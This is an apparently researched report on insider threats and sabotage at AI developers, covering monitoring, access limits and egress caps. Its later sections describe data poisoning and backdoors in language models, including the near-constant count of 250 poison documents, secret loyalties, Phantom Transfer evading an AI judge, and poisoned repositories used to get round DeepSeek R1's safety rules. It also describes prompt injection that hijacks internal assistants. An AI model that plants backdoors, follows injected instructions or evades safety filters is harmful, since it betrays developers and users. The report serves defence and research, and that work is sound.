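A flagged employee has only about a 7% chance of being malicious, even though the monitor correctly clears 99% of honest staff. Honest staff outnumber malicious insiders by 999 to one, so even a 1% error rate produces far more false flags than true ones. For at least half of flagged employees to be malicious, the monitor would have to wrongly flag no more than about 0.08% of honest staff.

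The number of different people wrongly flagged also grows with time, reaching about 570 in a year if the monitor runs once a month and its errors are independent. In practice, it would probably wrongly flag a smaller group of people repeatedly, such as engineers whose jobs involve moving large files.

Too many false alarms can make people stop responding to alarms. In 2012 three protesters, one of them an 82-year-old nun, got through four fences at Y-12, a US nuclear weapons site, and set off several detectors. A new alarm system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras that guards needed to check them had been broken for months. The protesters had time to hammer on the wall of a building that stored weapons-grade uranium before anyone came.

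Focusing monitoring on the staff who could do the most harm makes the list of flagged people more useful. Suppose 200 of the 5,000 staff can reach the most sensitive systems, and two of the five insiders are among them. Monitoring only those 200 would produce, on average, about two false flags and 1.6 true ones. The developer would have far fewer flags to investigate, but it would have to rely on access limits to contain the other three insiders.

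### What to do with the list

An investigator should check each of the 54 names without assuming guilt. Most will have an ordinary explanation, such as a new project, a business trip or a faulty record, which the investigator can often find without talking to anyone. Questioning colleagues too early spreads suspicion about someone who is probably innocent, and may warn them if they are guilty.

The investigator should start with the people who could do the most damage, preserve their records, and look for evidence that doesn't come from the monitor, because rereading the same file-transfer log would repeat the monitor's mistakes. Suppose independent evidence, such as an undeclared outside company, turns up for three of the four malicious insiders and five of the 50 honest employees on the list. This narrows the list to eight people, three of them malicious. The monitor missed one malicious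 insider and the second check missed another, so two of the five remain undetected.

A flag alone shouldn't lead to dismissal. If the flagged person could do severe damage within hours, the developer can narrow their access while it investigates, preferably without marking them out as a suspect. CISA's *Managing Insider Threats* advises a team to coordinate monitoring and other measures once an assessment suggests that someone has the interest, motive and ability to cause harm. When the investigator clears someone, the developer should record the case as closed so that the false alarm doesn't count against that person later. Tallying the results also shows whether the monitor's real error rate is near 1%.

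### Helping staff under pressure

In 92% of the sabotage cases that Bunn and Sagan cite, the attack followed a bad event at work, such as a dismissal, demotion or dispute. They think employers can reduce resentment fairly cheaply by acting on complaints, recognising good work and dealing with bullying bosses. The CERT guide also recommends positive incentives that align staff with the organisation.

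An AI developer can add confidential help with debts, and a contact for employees who fear for relatives abroad. A coerced employee who knows the company will help protect their family has a reason to come forward. But support won't deter someone who is content at work and wants more money. Bunn and Sagan also acknowledge that nobody knows how much resentment contributes to more serious acts, such as stealing nuclear material.

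Vetting can conflict with supporting staff. If investigators ask about mental health treatment, an employee may avoid it to protect their clearance. The employee would then be less stable, and their file would not show it. Investigators can reduce this risk by asking about conduct instead of diagnoses, and by not counting a request for help against someone.

### When someone leaves

CISA's revised guide covers the period of higher risk around forced or hostile departures, according to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar*. When a company dismisses someone, it should close their accounts and cancel their badge as it tells them, so HR must warn IT beforehand. People also tend to keep old permissions when they change jobs within a company, so the company should remove those permissions when they transfer.

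Closing a departing engineer's listed accounts may not be enough. The saboteurs in the study often used their knowledge of the systems to create ways in that their employers didn't know about. The engineer may also know shared passwords and access keys, which the company has to replace.

Someone planning to resign can copy files before giving notice, so the company also has to review what departing employees downloaded in their last months. It can use exit interviews to remind them which information remains secret. Neither step stops them from taking what they remember, which may account for the greatest loss of algorithmic insights.

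### Foreign nationals

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all employ many foreign nationals, and China supplies much of the world's top AI talent. Mint reports that several Trump administration officials think such companies weaken their security by employing Chinese nationals, and allege that some of these employees share secrets with Beijing. Their concern has a real basis, because a government can threaten employees' relatives who live within its reach, and an American employer may struggle to check someone's history in a country that won't cooperate.

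Bunn and Sagan describe a case in which ignoring group ties was fatal. In 1984, after the Indian army attacked Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple, officials suggested moving Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter. She refused because the move would have damaged her reputation as a secular leader, and two of those guards murdered her. But the officials proposed moving a few guards in response to a specific crisis, which doesn't justify excluding a whole nationality from an industry.

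The case of Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at the Los Alamos nuclear laboratory, shows the danger of too much suspicion. Prosecutors charged him with stealing weapons designs to share with China but never proved it in court, and the judge apologised to him for how he had been treated. Ames and Hanssen, who did spy, were Americans.

Nationality would be a poor filter even if it did predict risk. Suppose 1,000 of the 5,000 staff come from a rival state, and three of the five malicious insiders are among them. Staff from that state would then be six times as likely to be malicious as other staff. But if the company excluded all 1,000, it would lose 997 honest employees and still have two malicious insiders. Some of the 997 would go to work for competitors, perhaps in the rival state.

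Asking everyone in a sensitive role about possible sources of pressure is fairer, and probably more effective, than screening people by nationality. These sources include relatives at risk, debts and undeclared foreign contacts. Foreign nationals would have more to declare on average, so the questions would still not affect everyone equally. US law generally prohibits employment discrimination by national origin, although export rules can require a licence before some foreign nationals see controlled technology.

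### Surveillance and trust

Google's delay in noticing Ding's uploads is a strong argument for closer monitoring. Aviv Nahum, whose company sells insider-risk software, told the Wall Street Journal that employers traditionally verify people's identity and then trust what they do, so they miss threats that develop later. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but Martin and Mercer's account of when insiders turn against their employers supports his claim.

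Staff can object to surveillance on security grounds as well as privacy grounds, because disgruntled employees are more likely to become insider threats and less likely to report anything suspicious. Monitoring that people resent could therefore increase the risk it is meant to reduce and drive researchers to competitors. The word "insider" may also cause resentment. NPSA used to define an insider as someone who abuses their access or intends to, but in 2023 it widened the definition to anyone who has or once had access. The new definition may help a security team decide whose access to limit, but employees may take it to mean that they are all suspects.

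Monitoring is easiest to justify on company systems that hold secrets, where staff already expect the employer to keep records. It is much harder to justify on private social media and personal devices, where it would collect a lot of innocent behaviour and generate more false alarms. A developer can tell staff what it monitors, who can see the results and how to challenge a flag. Publishing the general rules also deters some insiders, and the developer can still keep the exact thresholds for a flag secret.

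### Whistleblowing and leaking

Monitoring can also expose employees who report wrongdoing. An engineer who collects documents to show a regulator that a model is dangerous may look just like a thief in a file-transfer log. US trade-secret law gives immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. California's SB 53 also protects staff at frontier developers whose job is to manage serious safety risks when they report certain dangers to the authorities or to responsible managers.

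These protections generally don't cover someone who posts training code online or gives it to a rival, whatever their motive. A good cause doesn't excuse sabotage either. Bunn and Sagan mention Oleg Savchuk, who allegedly put a virus into the control system of the Ignalina nuclear power plant to draw attention to the plant's poor security.

Disclosures to journalists are harder to judge. A developer can fairly object that publishing a secret gives it to every competitor. An employee may answer that the managers who receive internal complaints are responsible for the problem, and that regulators are slow or lack the power to act. That answer is stronger the more the developer punishes internal criticism.

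A developer can reduce the conflict between monitoring staff and protecting whistleblowers by keeping its insider-risk team away from protected reports. Staff need a confidential reporting channel that this team can't read, and a lawyer outside the team should decide whether a flagged disclosure is protected before anyone questions the employee. A thief could pose as a whistleblower to delay an investigation, so the lawyer should check what the employee took and where it went. Ten pages of test results sent to a state attorney general are easier to defend as a report than a complete training pipeline copied to a personal cloud account.

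## Limiting access to weights, code and meeting rooms

Vetting and monitoring miss some malicious insiders. In the hypothetical company of 5,000 staff, two of the five malicious employees escaped both the monitor and the investigator. A developer must therefore also limit what any one person can reach, copy or carry out of the building. Most developers would start with controls that need only new rules and settings, and leave those that need special hardware until last.

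### Fewer people with access

The simplest step is to shorten the list of people who can read the weights. Suppose each person on the list has a one in 1,000 chance of stealing the weights in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 63% with 1,000 people on the list and about 3% with 30. A shorter list also gives outsiders fewer accounts to steal.

RAND's experts disagreed about whether a few dozen people is a realistic limit, but the study describes a partial solution. Most staff don't need the file itself, so a developer can give them an interface that runs experiments on the weights but has no command for copying them. RAND asks for such interfaces at SL3 and wants their code kept simple, because each extra function could introduce a flaw.

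A short access list can be less secure than it seems. Systems administrators who aren't on it may be able to add themselves or read the disks directly. Attackers can also concentrate their bribes and threats on the few people who have access.

### A second person's approval

*Multi-party approval* requires at least two authorised people to consent to a sensitive action, such as exporting a checkpoint. An engineer requests access for a stated purpose, a colleague approves it, and software grants it for a few hours. This stops a lone insider, or an outsider who controls only one account. RAND introduces multi-party approval for weights at SL3. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not introduce two-person access for the most sensitive insights until ISL4, presumably because staff read notes and code too often for someone to approve it each time.

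Two conspirators can defeat the two-person rule, and so can a gang that threatens both people, as in the Northern Bank robbery. Careless approval is probably a bigger problem. If one employee in 1,000 is malicious and software picks the approver at random, a malicious engineer has a 0.1% chance of getting an accomplice. If honest approvers approve 10% of requests without reading them, carelessness is about 100 times as likely as collusion to allow the theft. An engineer who can choose the approver has a better chance of success, because they can ask a friend or a junior colleague who doesn't like to refuse.

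A developer can assign approvers, keep requests rare enough for people to read, and occasionally send a fake request to see whether anyone objects. It should also tie each approval to a particular program and destination. Otherwise, someone can get permission for a harmless test and then run something else.

### Separate repositories

*Compartmentalisation* divides information so that each person sees only what their work requires. For code, this means separate repositories with separate access lists. Compartmentalisation is the main protection against a planted insider who has passed every check, because that person can steal only the projects they work on.

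Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe how the divisions become stricter at each level. At ISL2, teams informally share sensitive research only with people who need it. At ISL3, the developer names each compartment, records who belongs to it and uses software to enforce the boundary. ISL4 adds separate encryption, so that even a privileged user in one compartment can't read another's files. At ISL5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. The study calls this particularly challenging for AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from several areas.

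OpenAI had much looser arrangements as it grew, according to a Reuters investigation that NDTV carried in November 2026. Five people familiar with the company's practices said it had stored most of its code in one shared repository and kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a platform for storing code, and Slack, a messaging service. Three of them added that employees often modified the tools they used to stress-test models, and that the company didn't always check those changes for security problems. Some staff had raised concerns before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and came away thinking that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic.

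A shared repository lets engineers reuse each other's work and correct a mistake everywhere at once, but it also makes every account with access to it worth stealing.

An outsider had already shown the danger of widely read channels. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging and took details of its technology from staff discussions, but did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024). OpenAI told Reuters that the hacker saw only Slack channels open to the whole company. This account suggests that the breach was limited, but it also supports the employees' complaint, since those channels evidently contained valuable design details.

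In its defence, OpenAI says it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories and now reviews its tools regularly. One of the five sources agreed that it had restricted access to such work. *The defender's window is closing* describes a security campaign that OpenAI had already run across hundreds of systems. After Reuters asked for comment, OpenAI announced another, with help from Cathedral, the start-up that had broken into Anthropic. It also raised its rewards for outsiders who find flaws, to as much as $172,000 for exceptional findings, according to the announcement reproduced in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026).

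The accounts differ partly because the sources mostly describe the past and OpenAI mostly describes the present. Outside tests suggest that the problems lasted into 2026. The Hacktron researchers reached the shared repository in July. Other independent researchers found flaws that let them read employees' internal communications, according to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times article syndicated in DT Next. These researchers said OpenAI at first disregarded their reports, but OpenAI said it acted on them immediately.

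### Why bulk no longer protects code

NDTV notes that OpenAI's dense, complicated repository may once have deterred attackers, but that AI agents can now sift through that much material. Size used to help protect code because a thief had to find and understand the valuable parts. Suppose a repository has ten million lines and an engineer can read 500 an hour. Reading all of it would take the engineer 20,000 hours, or roughly ten working years. At ten tokens a line, the same code comes to 100 million tokens, which an AI agent could read for $300 if the model costs $3 per million tokens. Many agents could also work on different parts at once.

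AI agents also reduce how much an insider has to copy. Previously, a thief who couldn't tell which files mattered had to copy many of them, and large copies are easier to notice. An insider can now have an agent read the code where it is stored and write a five-page summary of the training method. The summary may contain most of what a rival wants, and the insider could carry it out on paper.

An insider who uses the company's own agent to summarise code risks detection, because the company can record every question and every file the agent opens. Using a private agent is also conspicuous, because the insider must first copy the code or connect the agent to it. Developers can therefore recover some of the protection lost to agents by watching for accounts that read far more code than their work requires. Separate repositories with restricted access protect better, because an agent can then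 summarise only the files the insider is allowed to open.

### Narrower permissions for staff and AI tools

Under the principle of *least privilege*, each account can do only what its current task requires. Brockman says that OpenAI follows this principle and designs its systems so that several independent controls would have to fail at once for a catastrophe to occur. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026), the company also uses AI models to look for unintended connections between its systems. Such connections can make a modest permission much more powerful than it looks. In the Hacktron test, for example, access to employees' ChatGPT accounts provided a route to the shared repository. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began isolating its riskier research workloads so that breaking into one would not by itself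 give access to the internet or other internal networks.

Internal AI assistants need access limits too. A company may let its assistant read nearly everything so that it can answer anyone's question. If the assistant doesn't check the permissions of the person asking, an engineer can get a summary of a document they aren't allowed to open. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that security staff at frontier companies are increasingly worried about this. Companies can prevent it by letting the assistant fetch only what the person asking could open themselves.

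That remedy does not help when documents are already open to too many people. Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer charged over the hidden recorder, allegedly asked OpenAI's internal tool about executives' meetings. The tool may have stayed within his permissions, because the documents may have been open to every employee.

An outsider can also hijack an assistant by planting instructions in a web page or document that it will read. If the assistant can both read secrets and send messages outside the company, it may pass the secrets on. A developer can reduce this risk by never giving one assistant both abilities. Coding assistants that run on another company's computers also send the developer's code to that company, which may be a competitor. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would ban these assistants at ISL4.

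### Limits on outgoing data

An *egress limit* caps how fast data can leave a protected system. The developer puts the weights behind a connection that is fast enough to send answers and measurements but too slow to copy out the whole weights file. The table shows how long it would take to copy out different secrets, based on rough assumptions about the sizes of the code and the recording.

| What leaves | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second |
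|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 93 days |
| One hour of recorded speech | 14 megabytes | 0.1 seconds | 2 minutes |
| 50,000 lines of training code | 2 megabytes | 0.02 seconds | 16 seconds |
| A note describing a technique | 5 kilobytes | 0.00004 seconds | 0.04 seconds |

A terabyte is eight trillion bits, so stealing one takes just over two hours at a billion bits per second and about three months at a million. The slower connection stops an outsider who expects to lose access within days, and an insider who can't keep a transfer running unnoticed for that long.

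The delay helps only if someone notices the transfer before it finishes. Google took 19 months to discover Linwei Ding's first uploads, and in that time a thief could have copied out a terabyte about six times at the slower rate. A thief can also shrink the file by rounding the weights, which makes the model somewhat worse, and a copy a quarter of the size would take only 23 days to transfer.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about these bandwidth limits. Some called them incredibly useful and thought legitimate users would hardly notice them, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Both sides could be right about different systems. If a model writes 50 tokens a second for each user, at four bytes per token, each conversation needs 1,600 bits per second. A connection of 1 megabit per second can then carry about 600 conversations at once, which is enough for many research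 groups. A popular product with a million simultaneous conversations would need 1.6 gigabits per second, and at that rate a thief could copy out a terabyte in about 83 minutes.

The owner of a popular product can still cap each server separately. An attacker who controls one server then needs 93 days to take the whole file, while one who controls a thousand can take a different piece from each and finish in a little over two hours. Separate caps therefore work only if breaking into one server doesn't give access to the others.

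An administrator can switch off a limit that exists only in software, so RAND recommends enforcing it in hardware at SL4. Someone who can plug in a portable drive can still copy the weights and carry them out, so the developer also has to ban removable drives and guard the machines.

Egress limits can protect a very large file that has to pass through a connection the developer controls, but not notes, code, recordings or anything a person remembers. They also don't stop distillation, because a rival needs only the model's answers, which the connection is meant to carry.

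### Encryption while the model runs

Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit. But a processor has to decrypt them before it can use them, and anyone who controls the machine at that moment can copy them from its memory. *Confidential computing* prevents this by keeping the decrypted weights in a protected area of memory that even the machine's operating system can't read. Before the weights arrive, the chip sends a separate server a signed record of the software it has loaded. The server releases the decryption key only if that software is on a list of approved programs.

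This protects weights from a cloud provider's staff, data-centre technicians and the developer's own administrators. It is especially useful to a developer that rents computers from several providers and can't vet the people who run them.

Letting only approved programs use the weights fails if one of those programs has a flaw that lets someone copy the weights out. It also fails if one person alone can add programs to the approved list, so changes to the list need a second person's approval. Attackers with physical access may find faults in the chip or learn something from its power use.

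RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step for protecting weights, but RAND judged in mid-2024 that the technology was not ready for production. That judgement is more than two years old, so a developer should test current hardware before relying on confidential computing or ruling it out.

### Offices and meeting rooms

Employees discuss insights aloud and draw them on whiteboards, so developers also have to control their premises. Constantin reports that OpenAI has closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and keeps private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* adds that OpenAI uses fingerprint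 scans and develops some sensitive projects on computers with no internet connection.

These barriers keep out visitors and employees from other teams, but not team members or anyone who follows a colleague through a door.

Booking rules alone don't keep people out of an empty meeting room. At OpenAI, where a conference room was allegedly bugged, only executives and their assistants could book the room, and Alfozan had no authority to enter it, according to the Los Angeles Times. Yet cameras recorded him near the room nearly a dozen times in September 2026, The Korea Times reports in *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). A lock that reads staff badges can keep unauthorised people out, and it also records who goes in.

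At SL3, RAND asks developers to sweep their premises routinely for unauthorised devices. If a company sweeps a room once a week and never misses anything, a recorder planted at a random time will run for an average of three and a half days before it is found. Sweeping just before each sensitive meeting gives it much less to record. A radio detector may miss a device that saves sound to a memory card without transmitting, so someone also has to look behind the furniture and check the USB ports.

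Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add soundproof rooms, masking noise for windows and shielding against radio signals at ISL4. Some of the cybersecurity specialists they consulted doubted that these measures were necessary or worth the money, while those with intelligence backgrounds mostly thought them essential against states. The OpenAI recorder, a $24 device, is a good argument for locks, cameras and sweeps, but it provides little evidence about whether a developer needs shielded walls.

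### Logs and the first hours

A developer can't reconstruct a theft without records of who read, approved, exported or requested what. An insider with administrator rights may be able to delete those records, so RAND recommends protecting the logs with hardware at SL4. A simpler precaution is to copy each entry immediately to a separate system that those administrators can't edit.

Logs don't show who leaked a secret that many people had good reason to read. At ISL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest finding the leaker with *canary traps*, in which the developer plants false information. If each reader gets a slightly different version of a document, the developer can trace a leaked copy to its source. An insider can defeat this by having an AI model rewrite the document, unless the false detail is part of the substance and so survives.

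When an alarm points to an employee, the developer must either cut off their access, which limits the harm, or keep watching, which may produce evidence or expose an accomplice. The choice depends on how fast the damage could happen. An insider can copy out a terabyte in 2.2 hours, so software should block any unexplained export of weights before anyone investigates. If the alarm is false, an innocent engineer loses an hour or two of work.

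After finding the recorder, OpenAI watched the room with a new camera. Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026) reports that on 5 October staff found a bag elsewhere in the office containing Alfozan's wallet, his ID and a second recorder. Watching the room evidently helped the investigators, but whoever was responsible could have bugged another room in the meantime.

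In the first hours, the developer should copy the relevant logs before they are automatically deleted, and list what the suspect's account could reach. It should also find out whether the employee was the one using the account, since an outsider may have stolen it. If it decides to cut off access, it needs to do more than change the password, because open sessions, access keys and connected AI tools can keep working afterwards.

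Security staff shouldn't investigate suspected insiders alone. OpenAI's job advertisement for a *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response* describes joint work with HR, lawyers and other investigators. They can check whether there is an innocent explanation and whether the evidence would stand up in court.

The developer also has to decide whether to call the police. OpenAI went to the FBI about the recorder, but it had not told law enforcement about the 2023 break-in, because executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. That was a weak reason, because a company can seldom be sure who is behind an attack, and a private hacker can sell what they find to a state.

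### What secrecy costs research

City AM reports that OpenAI staff can discuss some projects only after being formally "read in", and that this has frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. It gives no figure for the delay, and the full effect would be hard to measure. A researcher who can't see a neighbouring project may spend a month repeating an experiment that has already failed there, and nobody would record the lost time as a result of security. Restricting access also leaves fewer people to spot mistakes. According to NDTV, OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open research culture because it attracts staff and can lead to breakthroughs.

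Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at OpenAI, argued for accepting these drawbacks in a 2023 memo, "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He worried that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. If he was right, faster research would have helped OpenAI's rivals almost as much as OpenAI. The company has since said it disagrees with how he described its security.

The usual argument against limiting access is that it slows a company down, and a slower company loses to its competitors. Will DePue, who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that competition is so tense that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Other evidence fits this description of their priorities. According to DT Next, when two employees asked for better monitoring of new models during testing, executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible to meet the release date.

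The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted generally agreed, on both sides, that the threat was real and that strong security was expensive. They disagreed about whether the benefit was worth the expense. That may depend largely on how far ahead a developer is.

Suppose a developer leads its closest rival by six months, and there is a 40% chance that a theft during the next year will wipe out the lead. On average, it will keep 3.6 months of its lead. Now suppose strict compartmentalisation cuts the chance of theft to 10% but slows research by 10%, which sets the developer back 1.2 months over the year. The lead shrinks to 4.8 months, of which the developer will keep 4.3 on average. In this example, compartmentalisation preserves more of the lead on average as long as it slows research by less than about 17%. If the initial lead is only two months, that limit falls to about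 6%.

These numbers are invented, but they suggest why leaders in a close race resist controls that a company far ahead would accept. They also leave out the harm to the public, which is much of the total harm if someone steals a dangerous model. A legal requirement for every developer would remove part of the conflict, because no domestic competitor could gain from lax security. Foreign competitors still could, and RAND warns in a separate study of regulation that overly strict requirements could limit innovation.

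A developer can reduce the loss without waiting for a law by compartmentalising only the techniques that its rivals don't yet have. Once outsiders publish something similar, the developer can open the technique to all its researchers again, unless the details would help someone build a weapon.

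## Protecting training runs from sabotage

Egress limits and separate repositories make it harder to take secrets out of a company, but they do less to stop *sabotage*, which is deliberate damage to a model, a training run or a system. Sabotage can be hard to recognise because training runs often go wrong by themselves.

### Four kinds of sabotage

A saboteur may simply stop a run. Staff will notice immediately, but they have little reason to suspect a colleague because chips often fail. In a cluster of 10,000 chips that each fail about once in five years, five or six will fail每 day on average. If a saboteur causes one extra failure a day, the engineers will probably blame the hardware and restart the run.

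A saboteur can attract less attention by degrading a run. The chips in a cluster work in step, so slowing one machine delays all the others. An overheated chip, a congested network or clumsy code can cause the same delay, so the sabotage may look like an ordinary fault. A saboteur can also make the model learn less from each day of training. Nobody knows exactly how good a new model ought to be, so the team may blame its own design for a disappointing result.

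Data poisoning is hard to spot because text from the web is already full of spam, errors and nonsense. Poisoned data can make a model worse at everything or slant its answers on one subject. Banerjee and Aarne think a consistent political slant is fairly easy to detect, since testers can find it by repeatedly asking the model about politics.

A backdoor may produce no visible fault until its trigger appears. Banerjee and Aarne also describe *secret loyalties*, in which a model pursues an attacker's interests in many situations without needing a trigger. They judge that current models cannot do this but may be able to soon. All models sometimes give bad advice, so a few disloyal answers could pass for ordinary mistakes.

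### The ByteDance intern

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu, in August 2024. In October it confirmed that an intern had maliciously interfered with model training. It said the interference had not affected its commercial projects or online services, and that rumours of 8,000 affected chips and millions of dollars in losses were exaggerated, according to TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024).

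ByteDance then sued him in Beijing for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), the company alleged that he had tampered with a research project's code in June and July because he was unhappy with how his team shared its resources. Insurance Journal (2024) called it unusual for a Chinese company to sue an intern, especially for so much. People at ByteDance told ifeng's technology channel that the company had at first left the matter to his university, but sued after he repeatedly denied responsibility, blamed another intern and complained to the police about false rumours.

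About a week after the court accepted the case, a paper Tian had written with ByteDance colleagues won an award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, according to Yicai's *Ex-intern sued by ByteDance wins global AI paper award*.

The court later ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan, about $70,000, for breach of contract. It rejected the claim for 8 million yuan and the demand for an apology, according to ifeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026). He also forfeited all his wages, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in UDN's *因「嚴重違規」遭解僱…字節跳動前實習生設實驗室 獲注資3000萬美元*. Tian describes the 500,000 yuan as equal to his three years' pay plus some of ByteDance's legal costs, so the forfeited wages may be part of that sum. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026. By then investors had put nearly $30 million into Tian's new AI company.

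Tian gave his own account in a podcast on 12 October 2026. He said another intern had been taking colleagues' computing resources and stopping their programs, and that complaints to the team's leader had achieved nothing. So he had GPT, the model behind ChatGPT, write a program that stalled or stopped the other intern's jobs. He said he did this about five times over ten days and did not interfere with anyone else's experiments.

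Former colleagues published a different account the same day. According to Huxiu's *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (2026), five of them gave their names. They say the sabotage began in March 2024, three months earlier than ByteDance alleged, and lasted until the end of July. They say it first affected LlamaGen, an image-generation project, and then Goku, a larger video-generation project.

The colleagues say they found altered training code in Tian's personal directory. Some of it allegedly made the model learn in the wrong direction, or take larger steps than the logs showed. Other code occasionally made one machine fall out of sync with the rest, which froze the whole job. They also say he changed how the program shuffled its data, so that nobody could repeat a failed run exactly and find the cause.

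According to ifeng, the team discovered the tampering by accident on 30 July, when someone looking into a fault noticed unexplained changes to the data-loading code on one machine. Login records showed that only the machine's owner and Tian had used it. The colleagues say Tian had been attending the meetings where they tried to work out what was wrong.

Tian's admission and ByteDance's notice establish that he interfered with training. The allegation of a longer campaign rests on his colleagues' own records, and he had not responded to their new allegations when ifeng published its report. The colleagues have a good argument against his explanation. They say LlamaGen used fewer than 100 chips and was affected before the team had begun to compete for computing power. According to a second Huxiu article, the alleged methods also wasted computing power without freeing it for anyone else.

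The damage may have been large even though the award was small. To win compensation for sabotage, a company may have to prove which failures the saboteur caused, and that is difficult when ordinary faults were happening at the same time.

### How little poisoned data may be enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, an October 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays roughly the same as the training data grows. This challenged the long-held assumption that anyone planting such documents on the web would need to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models safer.

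The researchers trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed in poisoned documents that taught the models to produce gibberish whenever they saw a particular phrase. About 250 of these documents were enough at every size, even though the largest model learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack did not work reliably.

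Gibberish is harmless and easy to measure, but it is easy to teach, so the experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could make a model write subtly insecure code. Frontier models are also much larger than 13 billion weights, and they go through further training that might weaken a backdoor. Repeating the experiment at full scale would mean deliberately spoiling an expensive training run.

Banerjee and Aarne cite a separate study of 24 models in which larger models learned harmful behaviour from small amounts of poisoned data more quickly than smaller ones. That study supports the worry about large models, but it isn't a replication because it tested further training of existing models.

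An attacker also has to get the documents past the developer's filters. Banerjee and Aarne consider a model trained on 100 trillion tokens and assume that 250 documents of about 1,150 tokens each, or roughly 287,000 tokens, are enough for a backdoor. If a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned text, the attacker has to plant 1,000 times as much, which is still only about 0.0003% of the training data. They conclude that filters would need to be extraordinarily accurate.

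The filter is more useful than their percentage suggests, because the attacker now has to plant 250,000 documents instead of 250, and many documents that share an odd phrase are easier to find. But a filter that wrongly discards 1% of clean text would throw away a trillion tokens. The estimate assumes that the required number of documents stays at 250 for a model far larger than any in the experiment.

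Banerjee and Aarne report one apparent case of data poisoning outside a laboratory. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories, and DeepSeek's R1 model was trained on it. Users could then get round the model's safety rules. The method required no access to DeepSeek. Outsiders can't easily confirm how R1 learned the behaviour without seeing its training data.

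Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers check the private data used in later training less strictly, which would help insiders. They cite an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to remove the poisoned samples even after researchers told it exactly how the attack worked. Some outsiders can also reach this stage. If a developer trains on users' ratings, attackers can prompt the model to give a slanted answer and then repeatedly give it a thumbs up.

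### Looking for backdoors in a finished model

If poisoned data gets through, the developer has to find its effects in the model. IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research body, ran a programme called TrojAI to study this problem. It began in 2020 and concentrated on models whose training data the user can't inspect. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes two main ways to detect a backdoor.

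*Weight analysis* looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is quick and works best on small models when investigators have similar clean ones for comparison. In a large model, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to detect this way.

*Trigger inversion* works backwards from a suspicious change in behaviour to find an input that causes it. It was arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's contests, but it needs much more computing power. The search is especially hard for language models because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 3 × 10²³ possible five-word triggers. Software doesn't have to try each one, but a trigger can also be an abstract idea or the direction of a conversation. Reese and colleagues call traditional detection methods obsolete for today's large language models.

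Even a successful search may not prove sabotage. The programme found "natural" trojans, weaknesses that a model develops by learning a false shortcut. For example, a model that has only seen cows on grass may rely on the grass to recognise a cow. An attacker can exploit such a weakness in the same way as a planted backdoor, so investigators who find a trigger still have to work out whether someone planted it.

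Removing a known backdoor is also an unsolved problem. Existing methods can reduce the danger, but nobody can be sure that the backdoor is gone. A developer may therefore have to go back to a checkpoint from before the tampering, if it still has one.

Banerjee and Aarne are somewhat more hopeful about detection, because they say that examining a model's internal workings can often reveal backdoors that ordinary questioning misses. TrojAI's experience gives good reason to doubt that this will work reliably on the largest models. But a company that trains its own model has an advantage over the users TrojAI was meant for, because it can keep the data, code and checkpoints and search them for tampering too.

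### Software that comes from outside

In March 2026 attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a popular package that gives programs one interface to many companies' AI models. Anyone who installed either one from PyPI, the main public source of Python packages, ran code that searched the computer for passwords, cloud access keys and other credentials.

LiteLLM's maintainers believed the attackers had got in through Trivy, a security scanner that the project ran automatically. The attackers had already compromised Trivy.

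The malicious versions stole credentials and did not sabotage training. But someone with a cloud access key may be able to change a dataset or replace a checkpoint, and a compromised package that runs inside the training program could alter the model directly. An attacker who compromises one popular package may reach many AI developers at once.

A developer can reduce this risk by installing packages only from its own store of approved versions. Waiting a few days before approving a new release gives other users time to notice a problem. This also delays security fixes, so someone has to be able to approve urgent ones quickly.

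### Keeping data and code trustworthy

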